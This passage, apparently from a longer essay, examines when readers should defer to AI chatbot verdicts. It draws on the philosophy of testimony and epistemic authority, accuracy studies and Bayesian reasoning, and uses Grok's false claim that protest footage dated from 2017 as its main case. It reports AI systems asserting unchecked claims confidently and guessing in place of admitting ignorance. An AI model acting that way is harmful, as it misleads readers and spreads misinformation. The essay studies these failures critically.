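# When to defer to what an AI says, and how its trustworthiness can be signaled

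## The question and the terms it needs

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok are built on large language models, which are computer programs that write text in reply to text. People use these chatbots to find information and check whether claims are true, and they often accept the answers without checking them. Philosophers have long asked when one person may believe something because another person said it. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, ask when operators follow an automated system and when they should. Both questions apply when an AI judges a disputed claim.

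On 18 October 2025, crowds gathered across the United States for the "No Kings" protests against President Trump, and MSNBC showed aerial footage of a packed park in Boston. The clip spread on X, where Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, repeatedly posted that the footage dated from 2017. Suppose a reader sees the clip with one of these replies beneath it. Should the reader believe the reply? What could help the reader decide, either on the screen or in a few minutes of searching?

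The reply was wrong. Copeland, Ma and Malhotra, of the BBC's fact-checking unit, BBC Verify, reported that reverse image searches, which look for earlier appearances of a picture online, found nothing from before the rally. Jacobson and Tuquero (2025), in *Ted Cruz said MSNBC footage was from 2017*, confirmed that MSNBC aired the footage on the day of the rally and found similar views from five local stations. Grok's mistake seems to have come from a proposed Community Note. X's users write and vote on these corrections, but an "experimental AI contributor" had drafted this one. Voters had not approved it, and none of its three links supported the claim about the footage. Pro-Trump influencers spread screenshots of Grok's answer. Ted Cruz, a US senator, made the same claim, though it is unclear where he got it. Grok eventually corrected itself and began to cite BBC Verify.

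In *Who gets Grokked the most?*, Mantzarlis (2026) strongly advises against trusting Grok on fast-moving news, but adds that its assessments may be more right than wrong over many posts. A reader who ignored all such replies would miss a good deal of correct information.

### How a language model comes to give an answer

Developers build a model in stages. They begin with a very large collection of text, gathered from across the internet according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The model repeatedly predicts the next word of a passage, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next word more likely. After enough training, the model can continue almost any text plausibly. It also learns many facts, because facts help it predict the next word.

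Further training turns this text-predictor into something that answers questions. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's handbook, describes three methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns form by imitating example answers. In preference tuning, which Verma calls teaching taste, it learns to produce answers that people rate highly, usually with the help of a second model trained to predict their ratings. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks the model's answers, for example by running its code or comparing its result with a known solution, and rewards those that pass.

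These methods reward truth to different degrees. People can prefer a pleasant but false answer. A program that checks results is less likely to reward such an answer, but it works only where results can be checked, and *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that work with such rewards often centres on mathematics and code. For open-ended questions, developers can have another model grade each answer against written criteria, but the training signal then depends heavily on the grader's quality.

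Training of this sort can't cover events that happen after it ends, so a chatbot has to search the web for them and write its answer from what it finds. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) measured how much web search affects accuracy. Over two weeks in February 2026, they asked six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions drawn from same-day BBC News reports. On the North American questions, the chatbots scored 89–97% with web search and 51–61% without it, while guessing among the five options would score 20%. The Boston error is consistent with these results, since Grok could not have learned about the rally in training and the note it found online was bad.

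*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that models guess instead of admitting they don't know because training and testing reward guessing. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns a tenth of a point on average, more than "I don't know" would. A model tuned to do well on such tests learns to guess, and its guesses can read just like answers it knows.

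### Why accuracy depends on the question

In the test by Suzgun and colleagues, the four best chatbots each got more than 90% of the questions right, but accuracy varied with the language and format of the questions. Across all six chatbots, accuracy was 79% on questions in Hindi and 89–91% in the other five languages. When the researchers removed the answer options from one day's questions, so that the chatbots had to write their own answers, accuracy fell by about 16 points.

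The largest drop came from questions with a mistake in them, which the researchers made by altering one detail from a real news story. One question asked what percentage of the policies in Project 2025, a conservative plan for government, the White House had started or completed "according to the Heritage Foundation", but the figure in the news story came from a different organisation. Grok 4 fell from 96% on ordinary questions to 70% on these, and GPT-5 fell from 88% to 19%.

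Developers have since released stronger models, but the unevenness remains. In late 2026 the best accuracy score was 68% on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a deliberately hard test of factual recall across fields such as law, health and software. *PROOF* (2026) compared 18 models, including small open ones, and found a gap of at least 19 percentage points between each model's best and worst subject.

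Chatbots are known to make mistakes about new pictures and videos. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, asked several chatbots about claims it was investigating and counted 39 major errors in five months, most of them about images or footage. The charity did not publish how many questions it asked, so the error rate is unknown, and Google objected that the test used outdated models through a channel for developers. Chatbots passed AI-generated images as real, but they also made the opposite mistake. Full Fact's *Grok wrongly claims footage of Glasgow fire shows blaze in Tel Aviv* (2026) describes Grok insisting that a genuine photograph was made with AI.

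No single level of trust suits all of these cases. A reader who trusts Grok 4 at 85%, between its two scores, trusts it too little on well-formed questions and too much on questions with a false premise. The reader can't just switch levels between the two kinds of question, because people who ask a question with a false premise don't usually know that the premise is false. Other differences, such as the language, the subject and the age of the event, are easier to see. In a few cases trust in the model hardly matters, such as when a computer can check a mathematical proof line by line.

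### Testimony, trust and reliance

*Testimony* is a statement that a speaker offers as true and that others may believe because the speaker said it. People learn most of what they know this way. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* that no individual has the time or capacity to master every subject, so everyone depends on the word of scientists, journalists and other experts. Philosophers dispute whether a program can be a speaker in this sense.

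*Deference* means believing or doing what a source says because the source says it. A reader who concludes that the Boston clip is old because Grok said so has deferred to Grok, but a reader who studies the linked articles and independently reaches the same conclusion has not.

*Trust* is an attitude, the expectation under uncertainty that a source will be right or will serve one's interests. *Reliance* is a behavior, acting on or adopting what the source says, whatever one feels about it. The two often go together, but not always. A news editor who has very little trust in chatbots may still rely on one, dropping a clip ten minutes before deadline because Grok calls it old and nobody is free to check. A colleague who trusts Grok may not rely on its verdict until a second source confirms it, because the newsroom's rules require one. A survey that asked both how far they trust AI would be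 a misleading guide to how they use it.

*Trustworthiness* is the property of a source that makes trust in it well placed. Trust can rise or fall without any change in trustworthiness. The screenshots of Grok's reply, for example, may well have persuaded people, but they didn't make the reply more accurate.

A *public AI verdict* is an AI's judgment on a disputed claim, shown to people other than the one who asked. Most chatbot conversations are private, but *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) describes how anyone on X can tag Grok in a thread and get a reply that others can see. These replies usually reach few people, but a screenshot of one can spread much further and may leave out the question that prompted it. People who see the screenshot did not choose to consult an AI, and if the question is missing, they cannot tell whether it was phrased fairly.

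### Two errors, and how far evidence should move a reader

A reader who meets a verdict can go wrong in two ways.

| | The verdict is right | The verdict is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The reader accepts it | No error | Accepts a wrong verdict |
| The reader rejects it | Rejects a right verdict | No error |

It is easy to avoid one of these errors entirely but hard to keep both rare. A reader can avoid rejecting right verdicts by believing every verdict, or avoid accepting wrong ones by believing none.

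Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, draw a similar table for posts, in which "incorrect acceptance" is believing an inaccurate post and "incorrect rejection" is doubting an accurate one. An error in one table can lead to the opposite error in the other. People who accepted Grok's wrong verdict on the Boston clip thereby rejected a genuine video. They doubted the news too much because they believed the AI too much, so readers who pride themselves on scepticism have no special protection against this mistake.

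To accept right verdicts and reject wrong ones, a reader needs evidence that tells them apart. Bayes' rule states how much a piece of evidence should count. It is simplest in terms of odds, which compare the chance that something is so with the chance that it is not: a 75% chance is odds of 3 to 1. The rule is

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds before the reader considers the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio here is how many times as often the evidence appears with right answers as with wrong ones.

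In an invented example, a chatbot answers three out of four questions of a certain kind correctly, so the prior odds that its verdict is right are 3 to 1. The reader opens a link in the reply and finds that the page supports the verdict. If 60% of the chatbot's right answers and 20% of its wrong ones come with a supporting link, the likelihood ratio is 60/20, or 3. The posterior odds are then 3 × 3, or 9 to 1, which is a 90% chance that the verdict is right. Out of 400 replies, 180 of the 300 right ones and 20 of the 100 wrong ones would have a supporting link, which is also 9 to 1. The other 200 replies would be 120 right and 80 wrong, so without a supporting link the chance that the verdict is right falls from 75% to 60%.

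Suppose the reply also sounds confident, but the chatbot sounds confident in 95% of its right answers and 95% of its wrong ones. The likelihood ratio is 1, so the confident tone should not change how likely the reader thinks the reply is to be right.

Whether odds of 9 to 1 are good enough depends on how much harm each error would do. If accepting a wrong verdict would do four times as much harm as rejecting a right one, the reader should accept only at odds better than 4 to 1. The prior odds of 3 to 1 are too low to accept the verdict, but the supporting link raises them to 9 to 1, which is enough.

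A reader who applies the rule to two pieces of evidence can multiply their full ratios only if the two are independent, both when the answer is right and when it is wrong. In the Boston case, someone who saw that Grok's reply agreed with the Community Note might have counted them as two separate pieces of evidence. But Grok had apparently taken its claim from the note, so they should have counted as one.

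### Justified deference and visible justification

Deferring to an AI raises two questions that are easy to confuse. The first is what justifies deference, for example whether a high enough rate of right answers is sufficient, or whether the AI must also understand what it says or be accountable for it. Marchal and colleagues lean toward the view that accuracy is sufficient. They hold that an AI system can produce justified outputs without understanding the truth, as long as it reliably tracks it. The second question is what would let people tell, in a particular case, that deference is justified.

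The questions of when to defer to an AI and how to signal its trustworthiness need separate answers. Suppose Grok were right about nineteen out of twenty clips like the Boston one, and philosophers agreed that this was good enough to justify deferring to it. A reader who did not know the figure could not learn it from the reply, and a reader who did know it still could not tell whether this particular reply was wrong. Conversely, a company could add links and a measured tone to every reply without changing the error rate.

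## Whether an AI's statement counts as testimony

A traveller asks a passer-by the way to a hotel, then asks a chatbot, and gets the same sentence from both. Most people would say the traveller may believe the passer-by unless something seems wrong. It is less clear that the traveller may believe the chatbot on the same terms. A passer-by can be honest, feel ashamed of a mistake and give their word, and some philosophers think hearers may believe speakers because of these capacities.

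Gelfert (2018) observes in *Testimony* that most philosophers accept that people learn from what others tell them but disagree about how and when. Four accounts of such learning differ on what a chatbot would need before anyone could learn from it in the same way.

### What the speaker has to contribute

Reductionists, who trace their view to David Hume, hold that a hearer needs independent evidence that the speaker is reliable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* explains that the hearer must have good reasons to think the testimony reliable, and that those reasons must not ultimately rest on more testimony. The hearer must also have no unanswered *defeater*, which is information that removes or weakens the justification for accepting a statement, such as the fact that the passer-by arrived in the city an hour ago. Elizabeth Fricker, a leading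 reductionist, argues against treating testimony as a single kind of source, since friends may be very reliable about their own taste in music but unreliable about politics.

An AI's answer can meet this condition even if the AI has no mind. A cook who has tried forty of a chatbot's roasting times and found them right has evidence that the next one will be right, but not that its tax advice will be. The ban on second-hand evidence is harder to satisfy. If a reader trusts chatbots on the news because of the scores Suzgun and colleagues reported, the reader is relying on those researchers' word and needs grounds for trusting that too. Asking a second chatbot to confirm the first doesn't help much if nobody has checked the second.

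Anti-reductionists hold that hearers need no such evidence and are entitled to believe what others tell them unless there is a defeater. In the eighteenth century, Thomas Reid compared testimony with perception and held that God or nature has disposed people to tell the truth, to believe what they hear and to have some sense of when to distrust a speaker. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* classes later arguments by C. A. J. Coady and Tyler Burge as a priori, meaning that they don't depend on counting how often speakers are right. Coady argued that nobody could work out what a community's words meant if its reports were mostly false, so the fact that people understand each other shows that their reports are broadly accurate. Burge argued that intelligible speech is a sign of a rational source, and that rational sources tend towards truth.

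These arguments carry over badly to chatbots. A chatbot's words get their meaning from the people who used them first, so its intelligibility is evidence of those people's accuracy but little evidence of its own. Training to predict the next word also produces intelligible text whether or not the text is true, which weakens Burge's link between intelligibility and truth. Later training for accuracy may do for some models, on some subjects, what nature did for Reid's speakers. But people can find that out only by testing the models, and then the tests, rather than a default, justify trusting them.

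On the assurance view, which Richard Moran and Edward Hinchman defend, a speaker who tells someone something goes beyond supplying evidence by inviting the hearer's trust and guaranteeing that the statement is true. A guarantee counts only because the speaker means to give one, unlike a fingerprint, which is evidence that a person was in a shop whatever that person intended. To testify in this sense, a chatbot would have to be able to give such a guarantee. *The Polite Liar* (2025) gives the example of a model without calendar access that outputs a statement that a meeting is at 3 PM. The statement has the form of a guarantee, and the user may well plan the afternoon around it, but the model had no way to determine the meeting time.

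Jennifer Lackey objects to the assurance view with a case about an eavesdropper. A friend tells you that the ice cream shop is open, and Evelyn overhears. She knows the friend as well as you do and judges speakers just as well. The friend gave the guarantee only to you, yet Evelyn's belief seems no worse than yours. Some defenders reply that the speaker must be reliable as well as give an assurance. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, Lackey answers that it is then unclear what the assurance adds. Her objection matters for public AI verdicts because most people who see a screenshot of Grok's reply are in Evelyn's position. If an eavesdropper can learn from a statement that came with no guarantee to her, the lack of a guarantee doesn't by itself stop people from learning from Grok.

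Lackey herself holds that hearers learn from speakers' statements, even if the speakers don't believe them. Her best-known case is Stella, a creationist who teaches biology to nine- and ten-year-olds. Stella has read the textbooks and tells her pupils that *Homo sapiens* evolved from *Homo erectus*, though she doesn't believe it. The pupils believe her and seem to gain knowledge that she lacks. On Lackey's view, they can learn this from Stella because her statements are reliable. Similarly, a chatbot's lack of beliefs doesn't prevent users from learning from it, provided that its statements are reliable and the users have at least some reason to rely on them.

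The comparison with Stella is limited because she understands the lesson and has taken on a duty to teach the textbook whether or not she believes it. A defender of the assurance view can say that her pupils are relying on that duty. The case shows that a speaker can pass on knowledge without believing what they say, but it doesn't show that nobody needs to be responsible for what is said.

### Freiman's three reasons and two new categories

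Lackey herself counts only persons as sources of testimony. In *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, Freiman (2024) finds three reasons in the literature for excluding machines.

Many philosophers think that testifying requires intending to convey something, and machines have no intentions. Elizabeth Fricker calls automated train announcements "fake testimony" for this reason. But she grants that a passenger who discovers that the voice is automated still has the same basis for believing it. Freiman adds that people learn from private diaries, such as Sylvia Plath's, whose writers did not directly intend anyone to read them.

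People also cannot assess a machine as a rational and responsible agent. Sanford Goldberg points out that when a computer gives false information, people blame the programmer or the way they used the program, not the computer. Finally, many philosophers hold that a machine cannot be the object of trust in Annette Baier's sense, in which the person who trusts can be betrayed and not merely disappointed. Trust in this sense is narrower than the expectation that a source will be right, which people can certainly have of a chatbot.

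Freiman accepts that machines lack all three features and concludes that they do not testify in the ordinary sense. He proposes a separate concept, *AI-testimony*, with three conditions. The output must state a proposition or allow someone to infer one. An AI must have generated the output and an algorithm must have delivered it, with no other human directly involved. The person receiving it must experience it much as they would testimony from a human. For that person to gain knowledge this way, the proposition must also be true.

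A virtual assistant that builds a sentence about vaccine doses from World Health Organization data meets the conditions. The middle condition rules out a defibrillator that plays recorded instructions, because people composed them in advance, and a phone that reads aloud a text message from Freiman's brother, because the brother wrote it.

Bell (2026) tests Freiman's definition in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, a master's thesis at Virginia Tech. In Bell's example, a student asks several chatbots for an essay on the collapse of the Soviet Union and submits one of the results. The professor recognizes that a machine wrote it but still learns something about Soviet media from it. The case may fall outside the definition because the student selected the essay, even though the professor learned from AI output. The screenshots of Grok's Boston reply raise the same problem, since a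 person chose to post each of them.

A year earlier, in *Analysis of Beliefs Acquired from a Conversational AI*, Freiman (2023) had proposed a category for the resulting beliefs, *technology-based belief*. Such a belief has a non-human source, like a belief from a fuel gauge, but comes in sentences, like a belief from a speaker. Philosophers explain a driver's belief that the tank is half full by the causal link between the fuel and the gauge, and by the driver's experience of the gauge. Freiman thinks this kind of explanation fits chatbots poorly because it covers signs and the reliability of devices but not the content of sentences.

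Christopher Green rejects the need for a third category. He argues that some machines do testify, because beliefs from machines and beliefs from people can have the same content and standing, draw on the same abilities in the hearer, and feel the same. Freiman replies that this would credit machines with intentions and responsibility. Green's argument relies on similarities in the hearer and the message, while Freiman's objection is about the speaker. Adding a third category doesn't settle which of these justifies the belief, and choosing between the two positions requires a view on that.

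### The testimony gap

Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, give a definite answer: the speaker's responsibility does the justifying. Their argument has four steps.

1. To assert something is to perform an action that one answers for.
2. A machine cannot answer for its actions.
3. So a machine's output is not an assertion, and by itself it gives nobody a reason to believe anything.
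4. So a machine's output can justify a belief only where one or more people take responsibility for it.

The claim that people are responsible for what they assert comes from the philosopher Robert Brandom. Someone who says an object is made of copper is committed to its conducting electricity and to its not being aluminium, and must defend the claim if challenged. The commitments extend to behavior. In one of Brandom's examples, a two-year-old announces that the house is on fire but doesn't really mean it, because the child has no idea that this calls for leaving.

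This is a plausible account of human assertion, but a critic can accept it and still ask why it should matter to hearers. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) suggests calling a model's output "quasi-assertion" if the word "assertion" requires beliefs and intentions. The speaker's attitudes may make no difference to how the hearer gets knowledge from the message. For example, parents who have found that their two-year-old says "fire" only when there is one have good reason to leave the house when they hear it, whatever the child means by the word.

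Sparrow and Flenady argue that machines cannot answer for anything because holding someone responsible requires being able to imagine that person feeling remorse or suffering punishment. They say people recognise such feelings in faces and bodies, which machines lack in the relevant way. They admit that this reason is contentious, but their argument needs only the widely shared conclusion that machines are not moral agents. Grok's eventual correction of its Boston error doesn't count against that conclusion, because answering for a mistake involves owning it as well as changing what readers see. *Chatbot apologies* (2025) similarly argues that even if chatbots could assert things, they would lack the first-person beliefs that an apology requires.

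Another of Brandom's examples shows why the weakest step in the argument is the inference that an AI's output gives no reason for belief because it is not an assertion. A parrot has learned to squawk "That is red!" reliably in front of red things. Brandom denies that the parrot makes a judgment, but he allows a listener to infer that something red is there, because the squawks correlate with red things. Sparrow and Flenady compare AI outputs to the squawks, but they also grant that a person may watch a machine over time, conclude that its outputs track some phenomenon and form beliefs on that basis. So the output does give a reason for belief to anyone who has evidence that it is reliable, which is also what reductionists say about human speakers.

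A listener who infers from the parrot's squawk that an object is red can then infer that it is not green. This counters a reply Sparrow and Flenady could make, that a squawk supports only a limited conclusion while a human report can serve as a premise for many others. The main difficulty in extending the argument from parrots to chatbots is that a chatbot produces sentences nobody has tested, whereas listeners can test the parrot's one sentence repeatedly. Chatbot users therefore have to judge from the chatbot's record on similar questions, and decide which questions count as similar.

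Someone who has checked a machine can rely on those checks and doesn't need another person to take responsibility for it. Most users haven't checked, and for them Sparrow and Flenady's account of vouching is useful. A suitable person to vouch for the machine has some way of telling whether it is working properly, and has earned standing among peers through past good judgment. That person need not be able to explain how the machine works, since long observation of its reliability may be enough. The wider community can later withdraw its acceptance, much as judges can revise a precedent.

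It is hard to say who could vouch for a chatbot's individual reply on X. The company that built the chatbot can test it on thousands of questions, but it does not read each reply before readers see it. It may also be unjust to hold someone responsible for claims they could not check. Inkeri Koskinen (2024) describes a version of this problem in science. Scientists often depend on colleagues whose work they can't assess, and on a common view this is acceptable because the colleagues are people who can be held accountable for it. Scientists now depend in much the same way on AI systems whose workings nobody can follow, even though these systems are not people who can be held accountable.

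Jülich (2026), in *No Certificate, No Categorical Speech Act*, proposes a way to supply some of the missing accountability. Suppose a citizen asks a reliable chatbot whether a cabinet secretary engaged in serious corruption. Under the proposal, the chatbot may answer with a flat yes or no only if it has a certificate of its grounds that auditors can check and the public can contest. Otherwise it must return "Undetermined". The citizen might accept a committee's finding that payments bought favourable lease terms and still ask why corruption counts as serious only above $500,000. The institution that set the threshold would have to defend it. The proposal would suit official questions with written standards better than questions about a video that appeared an hour ago, for which there may be no institution and no finding.

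### Text with nobody behind it

A similar argument has had practical effects on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss reasoning and AI. TsviBT (2025), in *LLM-generated text is not testimony*, argues that readers care about the thinking that produced a text as well as its words. A person who asserts something in public stakes some reputation on it, so others can track how often that person is right. They can also ask questions and trace a claim to its origin. For example, if Carol calls Alice a liar and Bob calls her a cheat, it matters whether both heard it from Eve. TsviBT holds that model text gives readers none of these checks, because no one investigated the matter or will answer for the result.

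Several commenters disputed the description of the models. One pointed out that GPT-5 shows its work on hard problems, writes code and corrects itself, which looks like investigation. TsviBT replied that the term referred to inquiry that ends in new concepts. In another comment, a user counted most large models as persons because they pass four tests, including expressing fairly stable preferences and tracking another character's false beliefs. These tests measure ability, so a model could pass all four and still have no reputation at stake in a particular reply.

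The most useful comment compares two imaginary posts. One contains a 2,000-digit number that disproves a mathematical conjecture, which anyone can verify. The other contains first-person accounts of human rights abuses, collected from Vietnam veterans in nursing homes. The first post is just as valuable if a model generated the number, but the second is worthless if a model generated the accounts, even if no reader can tell. The more a claim rests on somebody's word, therefore, the more a reader loses when there is no speaker. Grok's statement that the Boston clip dated from 2017 was more like the number, since readers could search for earlier copies. A chatbot's claim to have searched for them would be more like the veterans' accounts, unless readers could see the search results.

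Another commenter noted that much the same objection applies to a hired ghostwriter. TsviBT largely agrees that even if models had minds, text from a model would not be the testimony of the person who posts it. LessWrong's moderators based a rule on this point in *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*, which requires authors to put text that a model wrote or substantially edited into labelled blocks. One author suggested that writers instead declare that they stand by a piece as fully as if no model had helped. A moderator answered that people, including experienced members, are bad at judging whether they really do stand by such text. The people who vouch for a machine's words in Sparrow and Flenady's account face the same difficulty, because they can accept responsibility for the words much faster than they can check them.

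### Reliability without a speaker

Reliabilists about testimony hold that a hearer's belief is justified if the processes that produced it are reliable. These include the process that produced the statement and, on many versions, the hearer's skill in telling good statements from bad. Reliabilists therefore see no need to look for a responsible speaker. On their view, a chatbot that is right often enough on a kind of question can justify belief whether or not it means what it says. Marchal and colleagues lean toward a view of this kind.

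*Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) grants that model outputs are often correct, but objects that the systems producing them don't form beliefs, weigh evidence or have anything at stake. It calls for institutions in which people can demand reasons and take responsibility for their errors. A reliabilist can welcome such institutions as ways of keeping error rates low. The disagreement is over whether to believe an accurate system that lacks them. For any single belief, the reliabilist seems right that accuracy is enough. A driver whose navigation system reports a road closure, and is nearly always right about closures, has good reason to take another route even if nobody will take responsibility for a mistake.

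A harder objection is that the hearer may be unable to tell whether a speaker is reliable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case in which Rebecca says that one motorway is jammed and Umar says that another is clear. Rebecca is reliable and Umar is not, but you have no way of knowing this. Some reliabilists have to say that you are justified in believing Rebecca but not Umar, even though you have the same reasons for believing each of them. People face the same problem every day when they use unfamiliar chatbots. A chatbot's reliability may make a belief based on its answer a good one to hold, but it can't help users decide what to believe if they have no evidence of it.

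Bell proposes that philosophers reason about an AI *as if* it were a human testifier, unless it differs from one in a way that clearly bears on the question. The method, which adapts Mary Hesse's account of analogy in science, leaves open what a chatbot is. A conclusion about people carries over to AIs if the two share certain features, if those features explain the conclusion in the human case, and if no known difference keeps that explanation from applying to AIs. For example, a layperson faced with two experts who disagree can consider their past accuracy, their interests and whether other experts agree with them. Those features matter because they bear on who is likely to be right. AIs have counterparts of all of them, so the same advice applies to two AIs that disagree.

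Bell's main example is Amber Ross's argument about AIs whose reasoning nobody can follow. Ross argues that this opacity alone doesn't make deference wrong, because patients defer to surgeons whose reasoning they can't follow either. This partly answers Koskinen, but only from the patient's point of view. Another surgeon can usually follow the first one's reasoning, whereas nobody can follow the reasoning behind many AI outputs. Trust in those outputs therefore has to depend more on long testing and less on the kind of checking that colleagues provide for surgeons.

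The method also helps assess the anti-reductionist default, though Bell does not apply it there. Bell lists sincerity, vulnerability to the consequences of one's judgments, and being a fit target for resentment among the differences between people and AIs. If hearers may trust strangers by default because people are generally sincere and suffer when caught lying, these differences remove the reason for the default, so it doesn't carry over to AIs. The advice to consult past accuracy still applies to them.

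### A thermometer, an encyclopedia, a spokesperson and a chatbot

A chatbot has something in common with several older sources of information, and people may borrow their habits of trust from the wrong one.

| Source | What it provides | Who answers for errors | Usual grounds for acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer | Readings of one quantity | Its maker, or whoever calibrated it | Agreement with other thermometers |
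| Encyclopedia | Fixed sentences that people wrote | Its authors and editors | Its reputation, and corrections over the years |
| Company spokesperson | Statements on the company's behalf | The company | The cost to the company of a false statement, less an allowance for its interests |
| Chatbot | New sentences on almost any subject | Unsettled: the developer, the business that deploys it, or the user | Evidence of accuracy on similar questions |

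A thermometer that always reads two degrees high is still useful, because its owner can subtract two. A chatbot's errors vary too much from question to question to be corrected this way. An encyclopedia also has many kinds of errors, but every reader sees the same text. Its editors can fix a reported mistake for everyone, whereas a chatbot may give the next user a different answer.

A group can testify to something that no single member believes. In a case from the literature on group testimony, a United Nations commission published a report on population trends. Its members had divided the work, so until the report came out, no single member believed, or had evidence for, some of the claims that combined their findings. The commission still stood behind those claims. A company could stand behind its chatbot's statements in the same way. If an airline promised to honour whatever its chatbot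 told customers about fares, customers would have the airline's assurance, and it would hardly matter that the chatbot could not give its own. Few companies would want to make that promise for a general-purpose chatbot, which answers questions on every subject.

Users can also ask a chatbot follow-up questions, which they can't do with a thermometer or an encyclopedia. *The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) says that people now treat AIs as *informants*, speakers whose testimony they engage with, rather than as mere sources of information like thermometers. The paper regards it as inconsistent that people nonetheless dismiss what an AI says about its own inner states without considering it. But there may be good reason to treat the two kinds of statement differently. In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst (2026) traced where models' denials of consciousness come from. The wording was almost absent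 from the text the models first learned from, but common in the much smaller set of example dialogues used later. Šekrst argues that such a statement is evidence about the model only if it refers to the state it describes and is caused by that state. A chatbot that is reliable about capital cities may therefore be unreliable about itself, including when a user asks "Are you sure?" or "Did you check?"

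### Whether acceptance is the default

These views differ in practice over a reader who knows very little. Suppose someone who has never used a chatbot sees a screenshot in which one states that a video of a fire is old. If chatbots testify as people do and anti-reductionists are right, this reader may believe the statement because nothing counts against it. If reductionists are right, the reader needs some evidence that chatbots are reliable about videos. Lackey argues against the anti-reductionist default with a case much like this one. A man walking home sees aliens drop a notebook, which seems to be in English and reports that tigers have eaten some of their friends. He has no evidence that the report is false, but believing it would be irrational because he has no idea whether such writers tell the truth or use English words as he does.

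The two camps mostly agree about better-informed readers. Someone who knows that chatbots often misjudge new footage already has a defeater, so even an anti-reductionist would tell them to look for further evidence. On ordinary questions, a regular user has usually seen enough right answers to satisfy a moderate reductionist.

The case for requiring evidence before trusting a chatbot is stronger than the case for trusting it by default. Default trust in human speakers rests on honesty, shared understanding and the penalties for lying, and a chatbot either lacks these or has a substitute whose quality only testing can show. The usual objection to reductionism, that it asks too much of small children and of travellers in strange cities, is also weaker here, because adults can test a chatbot on questions whose answers they already know, without first settling whether it has a mind. But the test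 questions have to be of the right kind, and people who repost a chatbot's answer pass it to readers who may not have this evidence and may take the answer as the poster's own word.

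## Whether an AI's verdict should replace your own judgment

Suppose you have good evidence that a chatbot is right more often than you on a certain kind of question, and its next answer contradicts yours. You could replace your view with the chatbot's, or treat its answer as strong evidence and weigh it with everything else you know. Philosophers have debated this choice for human experts, especially since Linda Zagzebski's 2012 book on epistemic authority, and some now apply the debate to AI.

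### Whether an AI can be an epistemic authority

An *epistemic authority* is a source much better placed than you to find the truth in some domain. *Epistemic Authority* (Jäger, 2022) counts a source as an authority for you in a domain, at a given time and for a given goal such as knowledge, if you correctly believe that it is able and prepared to help you reach that goal. This ability must come from its being in a substantially better position than you.

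On this definition, authority depends on who is asking. A grandmother can be an authority for her grandchild on how fish breathe without being an expert, while an expert who can't explain anything to laypeople is not an authority for them. The source must also be sufficiently more reliable than the person asking, so a source that is right 80% of the time is not normally an authority for someone who is right 78% of the time.

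A false authority is a source that you wrongly think can help you. *False Authorities* (Jäger, 2024) distinguishes quacks, who wrongly believe they are competent, from charlatans, who believe or know that they are not. A chatbot with no beliefs about its own competence would be neither, but it could still be a false authority for its users.

Rico Hauswald argues that AI systems could be epistemic authorities. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, agrees that some may qualify, because they are more accurate than people in certain narrow domains and their users relate to them much as laypeople relate to experts. Some philosophers object that an authority must have beliefs and be able to communicate its reasons. Lange replies that AI systems already seem to serve as authorities, so this requirement must be wrong. But those who accept it would say that users merely treat these systems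 as authorities.

Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024), in *Experts or Authorities?*, argue that AI systems cannot be experts because they lack the understanding and intellectual abilities that expertise requires. According to *New Publication*, a notice from the Institute of Biomedical Ethics and History of Medicine in Zurich, they allow an AI only weak authority in certain contexts. They hold that a person who successfully makes an AI system part of their own thinking forms a hybrid agent with it, which can be both an expert and an authority. A patient might then defer to a radiologist working with an imaging system. The proposal helps the radiologist less, since she still has to decide what to do when the system's reading differs from her own.

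Mizrahi (2025), in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*, objects to Hauswald that language models cannot be authorities if they cannot take responsibility or be held accountable. Hauswald replied in the Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective, asking in the title why there shouldn't be reliable "bullshit machines". This resembles the dispute over testimony, where accountability turned out to matter less once a hearer had good evidence of accuracy.

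In *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, Majszak and Sartori (2026) separate authority from expertise, which Ferrario and colleagues discuss together. They argue that an AI could be a source of authority without being an expert, and that the categories of scientific instrument and expert may overlap. Separating the two seems better, since even a person can have either one without the other. Those who reserve "authority" for people still need to know what to do when a more accurate machine disagrees with them.

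### The track-record argument

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued that a legitimate political authority's commands replace some of a citizen's own reasons for acting. Zagzebski extended the idea to belief, arguing that an authority's belief gives you a reason to believe the same thing, and that this reason replaces your other relevant reasons instead of adding to them. Under this *preemption* view, you may remember your old reasons, but you no longer base your belief on them. Under a *total evidence view*, you weigh them together with the authority's verdict.

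The main argument for preemption compares track records. Suppose an AI is right on 90% of yes/no questions of some kind and you are right on 70%. Suppose also that "yes" and "no" are equally likely beforehand, and that your errors are independent of the AI's. Out of 100 questions, you and the AI will both be right on 63 and both wrong on 3. You will disagree on the other 34, where the AI will be right on 27 and you on 7.

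1. The AI is right more often than you on questions of this kind.
2. If you always adopt its answer, you will be right as often as it is, on 90 questions out of 100.
3. If you sometimes overrule it, you will usually do so when it is right. Overruling it in a random half of your disagreements would gain you 3.5 right answers on average and lose you 13.5, leaving you right on 80.
4. So you do best if your own reasons never overrule it, which means letting its verdict replace them.

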